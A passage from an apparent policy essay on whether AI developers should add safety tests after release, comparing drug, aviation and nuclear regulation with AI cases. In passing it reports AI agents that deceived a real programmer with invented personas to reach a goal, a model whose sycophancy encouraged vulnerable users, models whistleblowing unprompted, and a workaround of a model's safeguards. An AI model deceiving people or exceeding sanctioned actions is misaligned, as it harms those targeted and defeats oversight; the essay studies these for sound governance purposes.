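| Sycophancy in GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes. Researchers had studied sycophancy in language models for several years. | Yes. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guide to how models should behave, discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk. |
| Emotional reliance and mental health in GPT-5, August 2025 | Yes. The GPT-4o system card and the studies of emotional use came first. | Yes. OpenAI listed both as unfinished work in the GPT-5 system card. |
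| Models in the Anthropic–OpenAI exercise, released by mid-2025 | Mostly. Misuse, false answers and sycophancy were familiar. Whistleblowing was less so. | Mostly. OpenAI found that the results generally matched its research priorities. |
| Unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | Yes in general. Both companies had published tests of deceptive agents in 2025. AISI had never seen agents target real people. | Yes in general. OpenAI's framework covered models that cause severe harm on their own initiative. |

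Whistleblowing here means that a model reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders, such as journalists, without being instructed to. Anthropic first described it in the Claude 4 system card in May 2025, after OpenAI had released the four models that Anthropic later tested. All four models occasionally did it. Of everything in the table, this is perhaps the most likely to be a risk that the developer could not have read about before sign-off, although someone might still have thought of it.

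Whether the AISI incident could have been foreseen depends on how narrowly one describes the risk. Researchers had been testing for a year or more whether agents would lie to complete a task. The idea that an agent might invent several people to wear down a real programmer is much more specific, and AISI writes that it did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity. However, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach four days before the first unsanctioned action, so AISI had a warning that neither developer had when releasing its model.

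### How far the four cases can be trusted

We know about these cases because a company or an institute chose to publish them. A team that adds a test and finds nothing has little reason to write it up, so the public record makes late tests look more productive than they are. Suppose developers run 200 late tests in a year and four change a decision. If they publish those four and four others, late tests will appear to change decisions half the time, when the true rate is 2%.

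To estimate the real rate, a researcher would need a log of every test that developers added after sign-off, including those that found no problems, and a record of whether each decision changed. Even then, the researcher would have to judge which cases to count. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update because of complaints and monitoring, so a strict count of late tests that changed a decision would exclude the most dramatic reversal of the four.

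Some testers also changed the conditions under which the model was tested. Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI removed safeguards that customers would normally have had, and AISI added open internet access. If a model passes under the original conditions but fails under the new ones, the failure may be a problem that the earlier tests missed, or the model may be more dangerous without its safeguards. Testers could tell which explanation is right by running the new test both with and without the safeguards. OpenAI's October evaluations are easier to interpret in this respect because the company tested both versions of its model on the same conversations, though it had picked those conversations knowing where its models did badly.

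## Rules for late testing in medicine, aviation and nuclear power

In each of those cases, a company or testing institute decided for itself whether to run a late test and what to do about the result. US regulators of drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants have less freedom. Companies spend huge sums relying on requirements the regulator has agreed to or approvals it has given, so the law limits when the regulator can ask for more.

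### Agreements on how to run a drug trial

A large drug trial can take years, so a company wants to know before starting one that the FDA won't later object to the design. It can request a special protocol assessment by submitting its protocol, the plan for the trial, and FDA staff aim to answer within 45 days. If they agree in writing, the FDA accepts the critical parts of the design, such as which patients can enter, the dose, the outcomes to measure and the planned analysis. A company that has already started its trial cannot apply.

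Under the U.S. Code, the two sides can change the agreement after testing begins if both consent in writing. Otherwise, the FDA can change it only if the director of the reviewing division decides that, since testing began, someone has identified a "substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness of the drug".

The agency's guidance, FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), gives examples of such an issue:

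- New data cast doubt on whether the agreed outcome matters to patients.
- Safety concerns emerge about the drug or others of its class.
- Doctors and the FDA come to understand or treat the disease in a fundamentally different way.
- The company misstated or left out facts, and this undermines critical parts of the design or affects the protection of patients.

A company that hides a known problem therefore can't count on the agreement to protect it from questions about that problem.

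The legal test depends on when somebody identified the issue, not on whether a better reviewer would have spotted it sooner. The FDA has also promised the industry that it will not change its position unless there are "public health concerns unrecognized at the time". This wording can cover an obvious concern that reviewers missed, though it sounds closer to a foreseeability test. The guidance even allows the FDA to change its mind after re-evaluating existing knowledge.

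In October 2013, the FDA rescinded its agreement with the drug company Amarin on a trial of Vascepa, a fish-oil drug that lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The trial had finished, and the drug had lowered triglycerides. But large trials of other drugs had failed to show that lowering triglycerides in patients already taking statins prevented heart attacks and strokes. Amarin had to wait for a longer trial that counted heart attacks and strokes. That trial reported fewer of them in 2018, and the FDA approved the drug for wider use the following year. The FDA's late objection delayed that approval, but the FDA was right that the earlier trial couldn't show whether Vascepa prevented heart attacks and strokes.

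Such reversals are rare. Between the 1997 law that created these agreements and the end of 2016, the FDA's drug centre issued more than 1,000 and rescinded fewer than 1% of them. The procedure discourages casual reversals because the division director has to give the company written reasons and offer a meeting before deciding, and the company can appeal afterwards. The rate is also low because the FDA agrees only to the trial's design, so it can reject a drug with poor results without rescinding the agreement.

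### New studies of approved drugs

Section 505(o)(3) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2007, covers studies done after a drug goes on sale. Under it, the FDA can require a company to study a known serious risk, investigate signs of one, or look for an unexpected one when the available data suggest that it might exist. The FDA can require such a study when it approves the drug. After approval, it can require a new one only if it becomes aware of "new safety information".

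The definition is in section 505-1(b) of the Act. The information can come from clinical trials, reports of side effects, later studies, the scientific literature, the FDA's monitoring of health data, or other scientific data that the agency considers appropriate. It must concern a serious risk that the FDA has become aware of since it approved the drug. (For drugs with a special risk-management programme, later evidence about the risk or about how well the programme works also counts.)

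ACRP's *New Safety Information*, a glossary entry from an association of clinical researchers, paraphrases this as "previously unknown safety information". That could mislead a reader, because under the Act the FDA can become aware of a risk through a new analysis of existing information. If an FDA statistician rereads the original trials three years after approval and finds a pattern of liver injuries that the reviewers missed, the FDA can require a study, even though it already had all the data when it approved the drug. The definition does not depend on whether anyone could have foreseen the risk.

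The FDA has used this power for familiar risks. In September 2013, it required makers of long-acting opioids to study misuse, addiction, overdose and death among patients who take them, although doctors had known for generations that opioids are addictive.

The FDA also can't require a study unless side-effect reports and its own monitoring would be insufficient, and it can't require a clinical trial unless a less demanding study would be insufficient. An AI developer could sensibly do the same and start with the evidence that takes the least effort to gather. Juniper's maker could search its existing logs for long conversations before writing three hundred new ones, and write those before recruiting people to hold long conversations.

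As a result, the FDA can't order a new study of a risk it knew about at approval unless it has learned something new since. Its reviewers therefore have good reason to include study requirements in the approval whenever they have doubts. A company that violates such a requirement is not allowed to keep shipping the drug, which gives the FDA much more leverage than an outside evaluator has over an AI company.

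### Novel aircraft designs

An aircraft maker needs the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve its design by issuing a type certificate. The federal regulation *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* ordinarily requires the design to meet the airworthiness rules in force on the day the maker applied. An application for a large passenger aircraft is good for five years, and the maker can keep designing to those rules even if the FAA adopts stricter ones in the meantime.

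Section 21.16 is an exception. If the FAA finds that its regulations lack adequate or appropriate safety standards for an aircraft because of a "novel or unusual design feature", it writes special conditions, which *What is a special condition?* (2023) defines as regulations for a particular aircraft design. These must provide the same level of safety as the existing regulations.

A feature is "novel" here if the existing rules don't adequately cover it, even if its dangers are well known. In 2007, the FAA wrote special conditions for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, a type already known to overheat. Two of the batteries still failed in January 2013, one of them causing a fire in a parked plane, and the FAA then grounded the 787. Recognising that a design needs extra rules only helps if those rules, and the tests based on them, are good enough.

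Section 21.16 does not address dangers from familiar parts, so the FAA must also find that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe" before it certifies any aircraft. The FAA can refuse certification on this ground even if the maker has met every listed requirement.

After the FAA approves a design, the maker must still report certain failures, including engine failures and fires caused by a faulty system, within 24 hours of determining that they happened. The FAA can also order a new analysis of designs it approved long ago. In 2001, five years after a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800, it gave the makers of most turbine-powered airliners 18 months to review their fuel tank systems for anything that could ignite the vapour. The order covered designs certified as far back as 1958. A maker could get more time to design a repair only if it finished the review on schedule. This is a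 sensible way to set deadlines for late tests, because a company can commit to a date for finding problems before it knows how long the repairs will take.

### How the 737 MAX outgrew its safety assessment

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's new engines changed how it handled. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The original design could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the new limit was much higher than the one in Boeing's original safety assessment, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

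Boeing had rated unintended movement by MCAS in normal flight as a "Major" failure. According to the Indonesian report, as quoted by AirInsight, that rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. The safety assessment also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds. Malaysiakini reported that the crew of the Lion Air flight that crashed took about eight seconds, as did the crew who had the same problem in the same aircraft the evening before.

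MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so it's possible to work out how much the slower response mattered:

| Limit on MCAS | Movement after 3 seconds | Movement after 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 degrees | 0.6 degrees | 0.6 degrees |
| 2.5 degrees | 0.8 degrees | 2.2 degrees |

Under the old limit, MCAS would stop after about two seconds, so that first movement was the same size whether the pilots took three seconds to react or eight. Under the new limit, it was nearly three times as large if they took eight seconds as if they took three. The assumption about pilots' reaction time had been harmless and was now critical, but its wording hadn't changed, so an engineer who checked only whether the old statements were still there would have missed the problem.

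On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that a repair firm had miscalibrated, an error the airline's mechanic had not caught, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). MCAS relied on that sensor alone and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019), so the crash cannot be blamed on the outdated assessment alone.

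Redoing the paperwork might not have been enough either, because Boeing could have kept the three-second assumption and reached the same "Major" rating for the stronger MCAS. It needed to test ordinary airline pilots in a simulator that reproduced a faulty sensor and all the alarms it would set off.

The FAA was badly placed to demand this because it had delegated more and more of the certification work to Boeing. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that MCAS used the stabiliser in a way the regulations had never accounted for, and that FAA specialists would probably have asked for closer analysis if they had known the details. The FAA can write special conditions for a novel feature only if someone tells its staff how it works.

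The FAA reassessed the MAX after the Lion Air crash. In December 2018, its staff estimated that without a repair, the plane could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A committee of the House of Representatives published the estimate a year later. Despite the estimate, the FAA left its approval in place. It had reminded pilots how to respond to the malfunction, and it let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later.

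The repairs addressed weaknesses that Boeing could have found before the first crash. Boeing said MCAS would turn on only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never move the stabiliser further than pilots could counteract with the control column.

### Changes to nuclear plants

Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules, a backfit is a change to a licensed plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that is forced by a new or changed requirement, or by a new staff interpretation of an old one. Under section 50.109, in the eCFR's *Backfitting*, the NRC can normally order a backfit only if it finds that the change would bring a "substantial increase in the overall protection of the public health and safety", or of national security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs.

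Suppose a new cooling pump would reduce a reactor's chance of core damage from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 20,000, and the reactor has 20 years left to run. If core damage would cost society $20 billion, the pump is worth

(1/10,000 − 1/20,000) × 20 × $20 billion = $20 million

If the NRC considers this increase in protection substantial, it could order the pump at a cost of $8 million but not at $60 million. The costs include income lost while the plant is shut for the work. The NRC must also consider whether the extra equipment would create new risks by making the plant more complicated to run.

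This example is based on the chance of core damage because NRC guidance uses changes in that chance to help decide whether an increase in protection is substantial, along with a goal of no more than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of running a reactor.

The cost-benefit test does not apply when a change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, when a plant is breaking existing rules, or when the NRC redefines what "adequate" means. The NRC must order any change that is necessary for adequate protection, whatever the cost, although it can consider cost when choosing between equally adequate ways to get there. If the danger is urgent, it can act immediately and write its justification afterwards. The regulation gives no number for adequate protection, so the NRC has a lot of discretion where the stakes are highest. That is probably unavoidable, but it means the test mostly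 governs improvements to plants that the NRC already considers safe enough.

The backfit rule limits the NRC's power to order changes to a plant. A separate rule requires owners to answer the NRC's requests for information, and the NRC usually has to show only that the issue's possible importance for safety justifies the burden of answering. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster, the NRC used that rule to make every US nuclear power plant reassess its earthquake and flood hazards.

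It makes sense to hold requests for information and backfits to different standards of proof, because a regulator often has to investigate before it can know whether a repair is worth its cost. In Juniper's case, asking for the three hundred long conversations would be a request for information, and requiring a cap on conversation length would be a backfit.

The NRC defends its formal review of backfits as a source of discipline and predictability. The current administration wants more of both, and an executive order of May 2025 told the agency to set "stringent thresholds" for requiring design changes once construction is under way, according to an NRC proposal of July 2026. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency would no longer be able to order changes to a certified design just to make plants more alike. The agency would still be able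 to order changes in response to a danger.

A shortage of staff may be a bigger obstacle, because a regulator without enough experts can have the legal power to reopen a decision but rarely use it. The NRC has to produce a documented analysis for most backfits, and it is losing the people who can write them. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell as saying that those who have left are "the very senior, most experienced folks".

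### Applying these tests to AI

None of the four rules requires a regulator to prove that nobody could have foreseen a risk, but the rules as written would be hard to apply to an AI system.

AI products change much faster than drugs. A drug remains the same molecule for as long as it is on sale, while the GPT-4o update that flattered users lasted less than a week. The FDA's 45-day review of a trial protocol would have taken more than six times as long. Predetermined change control plans solve part of this problem for medical software, but only when the company can specify its updates in advance.

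AI developers also have no agreed safety standard to measure a late finding against. The FAA can ask whether a novel aircraft is as safe as an ordinary one built to its rules, and the NRC can estimate the chance of core damage, but nobody has an equivalent figure for a chatbot. If a developer had to show that a cap on long conversations brought a "substantial increase" in protection, it could measure how many bad answers the cap prevented but would struggle to estimate how many people those answers would have hurt.

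Finally, regulators have weaker legal powers over AI. No US agency has to approve a general-purpose model before its release, so an agency usually has no approval to withdraw. The European Commission can test and restrict a model, but it doesn't license models beforehand either. The developer usually decides whether a late finding is serious enough to act on. This is particularly risky with a cost-benefit test, because the developer pays for the repair while other people suffer most of the harm.

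AI developers have one advantage, since their late tests and reversals take little time or money. A drug company must recruit patients and spend years on a new trial, and Boeing's customers had to ground their planes. Juniper's engineer can run her test in an afternoon, and OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day. A reasonable threshold for starting a new drug trial would be far too high for running three hundred simulated conversations.

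| Rule | Kind of test | What the regulator must find | Difficulty with an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special protocol assessment | Material | An essential scientific issue, identified after testing began | The developer may replace the model before the agreed tests are over |
| New safety information | New | A serious risk that the regulator has become aware of since approval | Most regulators neither approve the model nor receive regular reports of harm |
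| Special conditions | Novel | A design feature for which existing standards are inadequate | There are so few standards that almost any feature would qualify |
| Backfit rule | Worth the cost | A substantial increase in protection that justifies the cost, unless adequate protection requires the change anyway | Nobody has agreed how to measure protection or what level is adequate |

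## Should added tests be limited to unforeseeable risks?

Stated precisely, a limit to unforeseeable risks might let an AI developer add a test after sign-off only if a competent evaluator, with the information available before sign-off, could not reasonably have foreseen the risk the test addresses. The limit would require the developer to prove that nobody could have foreseen the risk, which regulators of drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants don't have to do.

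This rule would have to specify whether a "competent evaluator" is an average professional or the best specialist alive, and whether the "information available" is only published research or also includes the developer's logs. Somebody would also have to decide disputed cases before the test runs. In Juniper's case, the engineer would have to persuade that person that no competent evaluator would have thought of long conversations.

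A milder version would stop regulators and customers from demanding added tests for foreseeable risks, but the developer could still test whatever it liked.

Neither the published safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind nor the EU Code appears to limit added tests to unforeseeable risks. Someone may have proposed this limit elsewhere, and a company can apply it without writing it down, as when a manager tells an engineer that she should have raised her idea for a test during planning. The reasons for the limit are good enough to deserve an answer.

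### The case for the limit

A developer's customers need to know that its product will stay available. On June 12, 2026, days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government order and had to disable both models for all customers. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, an official confirmed that the Commerce Department had used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access, the first known use of those powers in this way.

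Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but it understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a workaround. This is the company's account, and the government may have known more. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access to the models on July 1. People had been finding ways around safeguards for years, so this risk was foreseeable. If the government had been limited to adding tests for unforeseeable risks, it could not have relied on a late test of this one.

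Limiting added tests to unforeseeable risks would also stop people from changing the standard after an assessment is complete. A rival could design a benchmark on which its own model does well, publish it the day after Juniper's release, and call Juniper unsafe until its maker runs the benchmark. A regulator under political pressure could do much the same.

The limit would also affect planning. Juniper's long-conversation test can't delay the launch if it is run afterward, so a team that knows it can add the test later has a reason to wait, and users bear the risk in the meantime. Under the limit, the team couldn't add the test later, so it would have to think harder before the launch.

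Finally, specialists' time is scarce. If Juniper's staff propose forty extra tests in the month after release and each takes a specialist three days, running them will occupy six specialists for the whole month, when they could have been testing the next model.

The first two arguments concern the release decision more than testing. Anthropic's customers lost access because of a government order, and requiring written reasons for such orders would have protected them at least as well as banning late tests. The rival doesn't need permission to run its benchmark on a public product, and neither do criminals looking for a way around Juniper's refusals. A developer that follows the limit may therefore be the last to learn about a flaw.

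### Whether better planning makes up for lost tests

If Juniper tells someone how to make toxic gas, the gas is just as poisonous whether or not Juniper's testers could have foreseen that answer. A defender of the limit can accept this and still argue that refusing to add tests for foreseeable risks now will make teams prepare better for later models.

How much better would they have to prepare? Suppose that developers' models have 100 serious but foreseeable flaws, and that planned tests find 70 of them. Without the limit, late tests find half of the remaining 30, so 15 stay hidden until they hurt someone. With the limit, no late test can look for any of the 30. Planned tests would therefore have to find 85 of the original 100 for the limit to do as well. In general, if late tests catch half of what planning misses, the limit has to halve the number of misses just to break even. (The true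 figure is a little lower, because some flaws do harm before a late test finds them.)

Refusing to let teams add tests for risks they could have foreseen is meant to make them search more thoroughly before they declare an assessment complete. This won't help much if teams miss risks mainly because the work is difficult. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) called it "extremely likely" that the evaluations of the time would overlook important threats or fail to bring out a model's full abilities, though testing has improved since then.

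The limit would also allow only the late tests that developers are least prepared to propose. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers' safety policies barely commit them to looking for unknown risks.

### Judging the past with hindsight

People who know that something happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In a 1995 experiment, the psychologist Kim Kamin and the legal scholar Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those judging beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions. Most of those who learned that a flood had followed found the city negligent for not taking them.

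Under the limit, this bias would block tests when there is most reason to run them. If nobody has seen Juniper fail in a long conversation, the engineer can plausibly call the risk unforeseeable, but she has little reason to test for it. Once two customers have sent in transcripts, she has a good reason, but her colleagues will say the risk was foreseeable all along.

Defenders of the limit could propose that someone who hasn't read the transcripts decide whether a risk was foreseeable, using only the test plan and the research available at sign-off. This would reduce hindsight bias, but finding a qualified person, assembling the file and hearing both sides would take days, when the test itself takes an afternoon.

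### Reasons to keep quiet about a risk

A developer could use the limit to avoid tests that might produce unfavorable results. Juniper's maker might attach a forty-page list of conceivable risks to its assessment and test for only a few of them. The list would be long enough that the company could later reject almost any proposed test on the grounds that it had already foreseen the risk.

To prevent this, the rule could apply only to risks that the developer had tested before sign-off. Nobody tested Juniper in long conversations, so the engineer could go ahead. But the rule would then ban testing the same thing twice, regardless of whether the risk was foreseeable. That is not obviously a good rule, since elicitation improves.

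The rule could also deny protection to a developer that concealed what it knew, much as the FDA does when a company leaves out facts to get a trial design approved. That would work if someone found evidence of the concealment, such as an email, but it would not cover a developer that avoided learning about a risk by never asking.

The limit would also discourage honesty in people who have nothing to hide. Suppose a tester mentions the risk of long conversations at a planning meeting, and her manager decides there isn't time to test for it. The minutes show that the risk was foreseeable, so nobody may test for it after sign-off. She would have had a better chance of getting her test later if she had said nothing. A company that admits gaps in public would face the same problem. OpenAI did this in the GPT-5 system card, where it acknowledged gaps around emotional dependency and mental distress.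 Under the limit, that admission would have been the best argument against testing GPT-5 for them later.

This badly weakens the argument that the limit makes people think about risks early, because people who did so would have a reason not to write those risks down.

### Foreseeable in kind, unforeseeable in detail

Whether someone could have foreseen a risk also depends on how one describes it. Here are four descriptions of what happened with Juniper:

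| Description of the risk | Foreseeable before sign-off? | May the engineer test? |
|---|---|---|
| Juniper may give dangerous answers | Certainly | No |
| Users may find ways around Juniper's refusals | Certainly | No |
| Juniper may refuse less reliably late in a long conversation | Probably | Probably not |
| After three hours of talk about housework, Juniper may explain how to make toxic gas from two particular products | No | Yes |

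All four are true, and the rule gives no reason to choose one over another, so whoever chooses the description decides whether a late test is allowed. The limit allows almost no late tests if risks are described broadly, and almost all of them if risks are described narrowly.

Courts have struggled with the same problem in negligence cases, where a defendant is usually liable only for foreseeable kinds of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. An eight-year-old boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him badly. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords held that it was enough that burns from a lamp were foreseeable. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, decided soon afterwards, a worker knocked a cover into a vat of molten liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned another man. The Court of Appeal treated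 the eruption as different from a foreseeable splash, and the injured man lost. Judges can tolerate some inconsistency because they have months to hear a case and must eventually decide it, but an engineer who wants to run a test this week needs a clearer answer.

The best available fix is to count a risk as foreseeable if a competent evaluator would have written a test likely to expose it. Testers already knew that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so Juniper's maker should have tested longer conversations. The engineer would therefore lose, but she would at least know why. The people deciding would still have to imagine what a competent evaluator would have done, and hindsight would affect their judgment.

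Even this version doesn't work for open-ended tests. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, it used an AI agent that invented unusual situations, and nobody could say beforehand which risks it would find. The limit requires someone to name the unforeseeable risk before testing for it. That is possible after an incident, but the requirement rules out the exploratory tests best suited to finding surprises.

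### How European rules use foreseeability

The EU's AI Act uses foreseeability to decide what a provider must examine, and it doesn't stop there. The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out how providers of high-risk systems must manage risk. Under Article 9(2), a provider has to do four things throughout the system's life:

- identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks when people use the system as intended
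- estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse
- evaluate other risks that may arise, using data from monitoring after the system goes on the market
- adopt measures to address the risks identified in the first step

The third step covers risks that the provider missed, whatever the reason. If a company's recruitment tool turns out to favour applicants with long CVs, the company has to investigate even if its testers should have foreseen the problem.

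However, the fourth step mentions only risks from the first. A very literal reading would require the provider to evaluate an unexpected risk revealed by monitoring, but not to fix it. That reading is probably wrong, because Article 9 calls the whole process iterative, so a risk that monitoring has revealed is a known risk the next time round. Article 9(5) also requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks identified and evaluated under the whole of paragraph 2, as far as technically feasible. It would still have been better for the fourth step to mention the third.

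Article 9(8) of the Act requires testing before the system goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has already defined. It does not prohibit testing afterwards. Fixing the standards early therefore provides some of the discipline that the limit's defenders want, while still allowing tests to be added later.

Article 82 makes assessments even less final. According to the European Commission's *Article 82* page, a national authority may evaluate a high-risk system and find that it complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or another public interest. The authority must then require the company to remove the risk, and can set a deadline. The company has to correct every affected system it has made available in the EU. The Commission reviews whether the national measure was justified, which protects companies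 from an authority that overreacts without preventing anyone from gathering evidence. None of this depends on whether anyone could have foreseen the danger.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models who follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* do nearly the opposite of limiting added tests to unforeseeable risks, because the appearance of a danger they listed in advance is a ground for reassessment. The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and it generally requires developers to give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer may not retaliate against those evaluators for their findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, and ordinarily cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. These protections cover obvious flaws as well as unexpected ones.

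American proposals use foreseeability in a similar way. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a set of recommendations for legislators, follows California's SB 53 in defining a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to significant death, injury or damage. It would be strange to combine this definition with a rule limiting added tests to unforeseeable risks. Developers would be responsible for foreseeable risks, but after sign-off they could add tests only for risks that the definition doesn't cover.

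### How the four rules would have treated real cases

A ban on all added tests would have blocked every late test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, while a rule allowing tests at any time would have blocked none. The other two rules are harder to apply. For the rule that allows tests only on stated grounds, the table uses the EU Code's five examples as the list of permitted reasons, although the Code itself doesn't forbid tests for other reasons.

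| Late test | Unforeseeable-only limit | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring GPT-4o for sycophancy | Blocked. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk before release. | Allowed. The failed April update had shown that earlier tests missed it. |
| Scoring ChatGPT's August 2025 model on emotional reliance and mental health | Blocked. OpenAI had already listed both as unfinished work. | Allowed. OpenAI had seen failures in use and had better tests. |
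| Anthropic and OpenAI testing each other's models | Mostly blocked. Unprompted whistleblowing might qualify. | Mostly blocked. No particular event prompted the exercise. |
| AISI's comparison of two cyber ranges | Blocked. Everyone knew that models might be good at hacking. | Arguable. A new range might count as a better method. |

In the first case, even the strictest rule would have done little damage. The four rules restrict testing, and OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update because of what it saw in use, so all four would have allowed the withdrawal.

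The second case shows a less obvious drawback of the limit. Under it, OpenAI could still have run its two new tests on the October model, which hadn't been released when it wrote them. But it could not have run them on the August model. Without those earlier scores for comparison, OpenAI could not have told from the October model's good scores whether the fix had worked.

The exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI is the strongest case against limiting added tests to a list of stated grounds. Nothing had gone wrong, so no event on the list would have justified the tests, yet each company learned where its own tests were too narrow. A developer that prefers such a list should at least include an outside team's wish to examine the system.

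Limiting added tests to unforeseeable risks would have blocked AISI's comparison as a routine cyber test. Nobody would then have learned that Mythos 5 would deceive a real programmer to achieve its goal, but the programmer would have been left alone. This is the only one of the four cases where banning the late test would have prevented a harmful act. AISI could also have prevented it by disconnecting the agents from the internet, which would have lost much less information.

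Stated grounds therefore give better results than the unforeseeable-only limit in at least two of the four cases and worse results in none. Testing at any time gives the best results if the testers work safely. Four published cases can't establish how often this would hold, but the limit fails in them because most problems with AI models are ones that someone has already worried about.

### Five compromises

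A developer that wants neither extreme could allow a late test only if the result might materially change the case for release. This rule would exclude the rival's self-serving benchmark and easily admit a test of long conversations. But people often can't tell whether a result will be material until they have it. AISI's comparison of cyber ranges, for example, would have looked routine before it was run. Materiality works much better as a condition for reopening a decision, because the result is known by then.

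Another option is to keep the limit but make an exception for severe harm. Anyone could then test whether a system gives help with nerve agents at any time, however obvious the risk. This would allow the most important tests, but not the ones developers have most often needed. The exception wouldn't cover a test for recipes that make toxic gas from cleaning products, because the gas would endanger only a household. It probably wouldn't have covered GPT-4o's sycophancy either, although the model was encouraging vulnerable people to act on impulse. An engineer could also describe almost any flaw as the first step to a catastrophe, so somebody would have to hold hearings about severity instead of foreseeability.

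Limiting added tests by cost and labor deals directly with scarce staff time. Juniper's maker could let any engineer run added tests that cost up to $25,000 and need no more than two days of a specialist's time, and require approval for anything larger. The long-conversation test would go ahead without a meeting, but a two-month laboratory study would rightly have to compete with other work. The company should count the time spent checking flagged answers as well as running the test, or inexpensive tests that flag hundreds of harmless answers will overwhelm its specialists.

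With a fixed window for objections, developers know when they can stop waiting. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US legislation, would apply this idea to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Once the Center had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release and finish by a legal deadline. If it missed the deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Center could recommend safeguards but could not block a release.

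Khan (2026), an independent critique also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that such a gate works only to the extent that the evaluator has the capacity to carry out the evaluations. Suppose five developers each release six models a year that need evaluating, and each evaluation takes a team three weeks, for a total of 90 weeks of work. If the Center has one team that works 48 weeks a year, it can finish 16 evaluations, and the other 14 models are released without being evaluated. A developer could also use up the review period by answering questions slowly, so the law should pause it while the Center is waiting for an answer.

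A fixed window for proposing tests works for objections that people already have. Juniper's maker could give all its staff ten working days before sign-off to propose tests, and answer every proposal in writing. But its customers' transcripts arrived a week after sign-off, so no window that closed before release could have included them. OpenAI's proposal avoids the worst of this problem because it limits only the official wait, and companies remain free to share models with other testers before or alongside the Center's review.

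The fifth compromise, and the best one, is to let people test freely but set a high bar for reopening the decision. This protects customers and investors from constant reversals while still letting people learn about risks. Anthropic's framework includes a similar policy option for government. An agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an independent evaluator's finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and not on its own view of the model's risk. It could then fine the developer, block further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Another option would require the agency to go to court, and any emergency restrictions would lapse after a set period unless a judge upheld them.

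Anthropic published these ideas two days before the government ordered it to suspend Fable 5. Under the court option, the order would have had an expiry date, and the government would have had to defend its evidence to a judge. But the restriction on agencies has a serious drawback. If government specialists with classified information spot a danger the independent evaluator missed, they would have to persuade someone else to write it down before the agency could act.

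The bar for reopening an assessment should depend on what the developer would do next. Suppose that doing nothing during a week-long investigation would cause $2 million of harm if the suspected flaw in Juniper is real. Capping conversation length for that week would prevent the harm and cost $40,000 in lost business, so the cap is worth imposing if the chance that the flaw is real exceeds $40,000 ÷ $2 million, or 2%. Taking Juniper off the market for the week would cost $1 million, so the chance would have to exceed 50%. The company should therefore impose the cap because of the two transcripts alone, but wait for the three hundred conversations before considering anything more drastic.

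Lawyers may object that unrestricted testing produces evidence against the company. If an engineer finds nine failures and the head of safety leaves Juniper on sale, a plaintiff will eventually read about it. This does deter testing, but limiting tests to unforeseeable risks offers little protection, because the plaintiff can also read that the company received two transcripts and forbade its staff to investigate. The EU Code helps a little by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company that sets its standard in advance and follows it also has a reasonable defense in court.

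### Keeping a separate record of lateness

Free testing still gives the team a reason to wait until after the launch, when the same test costs $150,000 less. A company can remove much of this temptation by recording the test result as evidence about Juniper, whenever it arrives, and separately recording the test's lateness as evidence about the people who planned the assessment.

For each added test, the record would state:

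1. when someone first proposed the test, and what prompted it
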